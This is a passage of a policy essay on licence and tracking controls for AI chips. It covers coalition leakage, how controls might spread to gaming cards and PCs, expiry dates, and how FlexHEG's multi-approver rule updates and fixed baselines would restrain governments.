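Anyone who wants an uncontrolled chip can buy one in a country that has not mandated the controls. A country with a mandate could ban imports of uncontrolled chips, but a graphics card is small enough to smuggle in a suitcase. The ban also wouldn't stop developers from training a model abroad and sending it back over the internet.

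Even a large coalition would leave a lot of hardware uncontrolled. If people bought 30 million graphics cards a year and countries that account for 90% of sales adopted the control, the other countries would still buy 3 million uncontrolled cards a year. The hidden project in the earlier examples needed about 8,000 average cards, so one year of uncontrolled sales could supply 375 such projects.

The objection is weaker if the rule applies to the companies that design chips, wherever they sell them. Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, design nearly all gaming graphics chips, so the United States could cover most of the world's supply by combining an export rule with a domestic law. However, that would give foreign buyers a reason to support competitors such as Moore Threads, a Chinese graphics card company. The United States has no comparable advantage in microcontrollers, which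 are made by companies in many countries.

Huizenga's amendment allows for this problem even in accelerators. Commerce would assess foreign competition every year. It could waive the requirements if three conditions were met: they unduly burdened American competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national security, and Commerce's other export powers had not dealt with a sufficient supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed figures. A universal control would need a much stronger answer than a waiver, because a waiver would end the scheme once the foreign supply was large enough.

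### Do narrow controls make wider ones likelier?

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several ways one policy can lead to another. In the simplest, the first policy makes the next one cheaper. For instance, a city may install street cameras to deter robbery, and voters who would never have paid for cameras to track people may accept tracking once the cameras are there. People may also come to see a policy as reasonable because it is already law.

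Once AI chips have a secure licence check, a manufacturer could reuse the design in gaming cards at little extra cost. The licensing agency would already have trained staff and a working server, and its contractors would want more business. Officials could also present a rule covering more devices as a routine update.

Controls could also spread as consumer chips get faster and regulators lower the performance threshold. Suppose a rule covers any chip at least as fast as an H100, and the speed of gaming cards doubles every two and a half years. A top gaming card is now about a fifth as fast as an H100, so its successors would come under the rule in just under six years without any change in the law. If regulators also cut the threshold by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms, the cards would come under it in 14 months. Ordinary laptops would follow in less than four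 years if they improved at the same rate as gaming cards.

The record so far is mixed:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US export limits reach the fastest gaming cards | Wider |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops a planned system of limits on AI chip exports to most of the world | Narrower |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | The proposed chip security rule no longer requires location verification and accepts site inspections instead | Weaker |
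| May 2025 to June 2026 | The main deadline moves from 180 days to a year, and the Act gains an explicit exclusion for chips not meant for data centres | Narrower and slower |
| November 2026 | Nvidia's optional tracking becomes a requirement for some foreign cloud companies | Wider |
| November 2026 | Commerce tightens rules on renting chips abroad | Wider |

The August 2025 entry comes from a draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), that required every covered chip to permit location verification before export. The earlier coverage comes from a House China Select Committee text that defines covered chips by export category. Industry lobbying and a change of government can reverse or weaken a control. But apart from the 2023 limits on gaming cards, these changes mainly concern chips with a few powerful corporate buyers. Laptop owners would have less influence over a technical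 rule, although they have far more votes.

People who think the controls can be confined rely partly on legal limits such as the amendment's data-centre test. Congress can repeal such a limit, but only openly. An expiry date is a stronger limit because the control ends if Congress does nothing. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004. A surveillance power in the Patriot Act also lapsed in 2020, but only after Congress had renewed it several times.

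If each renewal had an independent 90% chance of passing, a control that expired every year would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten renewals. A control that expired every five years would face two renewals over the same period and have an 81% chance of surviving both. Both figures would rise if supporters attached each renewal to a bill that Congress had to pass. Huizenga's amendment has no expiry date.

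The hardware also remains after the law expires. If a chip needs a new licence each week, it will stop working when the law lapses unless someone issues a permanent one. Designers could reduce the danger by including circuits that produce reports but not circuits that enforce a licence. This would rule out licence enforcement, the strongest form of control, on chips without suitable firmware. It would be less reliable on chips that accept updates, because the manufacturer might be able to add a licence check in software later.

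Gradual expansion is most plausible from AI accelerators to top gaming cards, which have similar designs and can do the same work. It is much less plausible from PCs to microcontrollers, where the extra cost is large and the benefit is close to zero. A narrow control could therefore expand a great deal without reaching every processor.

### How FlexHEG would change its own rules

FlexHEG's rule-checking processor would accept new rules after a chip left the factory, but only if enough approvers had signed them. The approvers might be states, an international agency or the manufacturer.

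Suppose there are five approvers. A new rule needs a supermajority of four signatures, while an extension of the current rules needs three. Each set of rules expires after six months. The result of a vote depends on how many approvers refuse to sign:

| Refusals | Proposed new rule | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Takes effect | Replaced |
| 2 | Fails | Can continue |
| 3 or more | Fails | Expire |

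When the rules expire, the chip falls back to a baseline set of rules that no signature can change. If the baseline allows ordinary computing, three approvers can end an oppressive rule by refusing to extend it. The same refusal would shut down every device if the baseline allowed nothing. Some states might prefer a strict baseline for accelerators, so that nobody could escape a treaty by blocking renewals, but only a permissive one would be safe for phones and PCs.

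A ratchet makes change easier in one direction than the other. The chips could require three of five signatures to loosen a rule and all five to tighten it, which would make it harder to expand the controls. A government worried about dangerous AI might want the reverse. In either case, the processor has to determine which of two rules is stricter. That is easy when the rules are numbers, such as a limit on operations, but much harder when a rule is a program, because a new version might be looser in one way and stricter in another, such as by raising the limit on computing while requiring a location report.

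### Would the procedure restrain a government that controls the keys?

Requiring several approvers would not stop controls from spreading if the government controlled enough of them to adopt a rule. Five agencies that answer to the same president don't make independent decisions, even if each has to sign. The Clipper chip had this weakness, since both bodies that held its keys were part of the executive branch. Courts or opposition parties could hold some of the keys instead, but a government that controlled the courts could still get their signatures.

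Foreign approvers are harder to control. If two of the five approvers belong to rival states, a government that controls the other three can't adopt a new rule when adoption requires four signatures. However, it could keep the current rules in force indefinitely, because an extension needs only three, so an expiry date would only inconvenience it.

A government could also bypass the vote by controlling only the manufacturer, if the manufacturer alone can replace the firmware that counts signatures. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write and sign software to help unlock an iPhone used by a mass shooter. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the government had that power. To prevent a government from bypassing the vote this way, FlexHEG would have to require the same approvals for changes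 to its firmware as for changes to its rules.

To help guard against secret changes, devices could be designed to accept a new rule only after it had been in a public record for, say, 90 days. Voters and courts would have time to object before it took effect. The delay would be a nuisance in an emergency, so governments would probably ask for an exception, and whoever could declare an emergency could then avoid the delay.

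The fixed baseline is the strongest restraint because no combination of keys can alter it. If a PC's baseline guaranteed ordinary computing without a licence, even a government that controlled every approver could not remove that guarantee through an update. The government could still outlaw the PC's use or ban sales of new PCs with the same baseline. If PCs last eight years on average, as assumed earlier, half of the protected machines would be gone about five and a half years after a sales ban.
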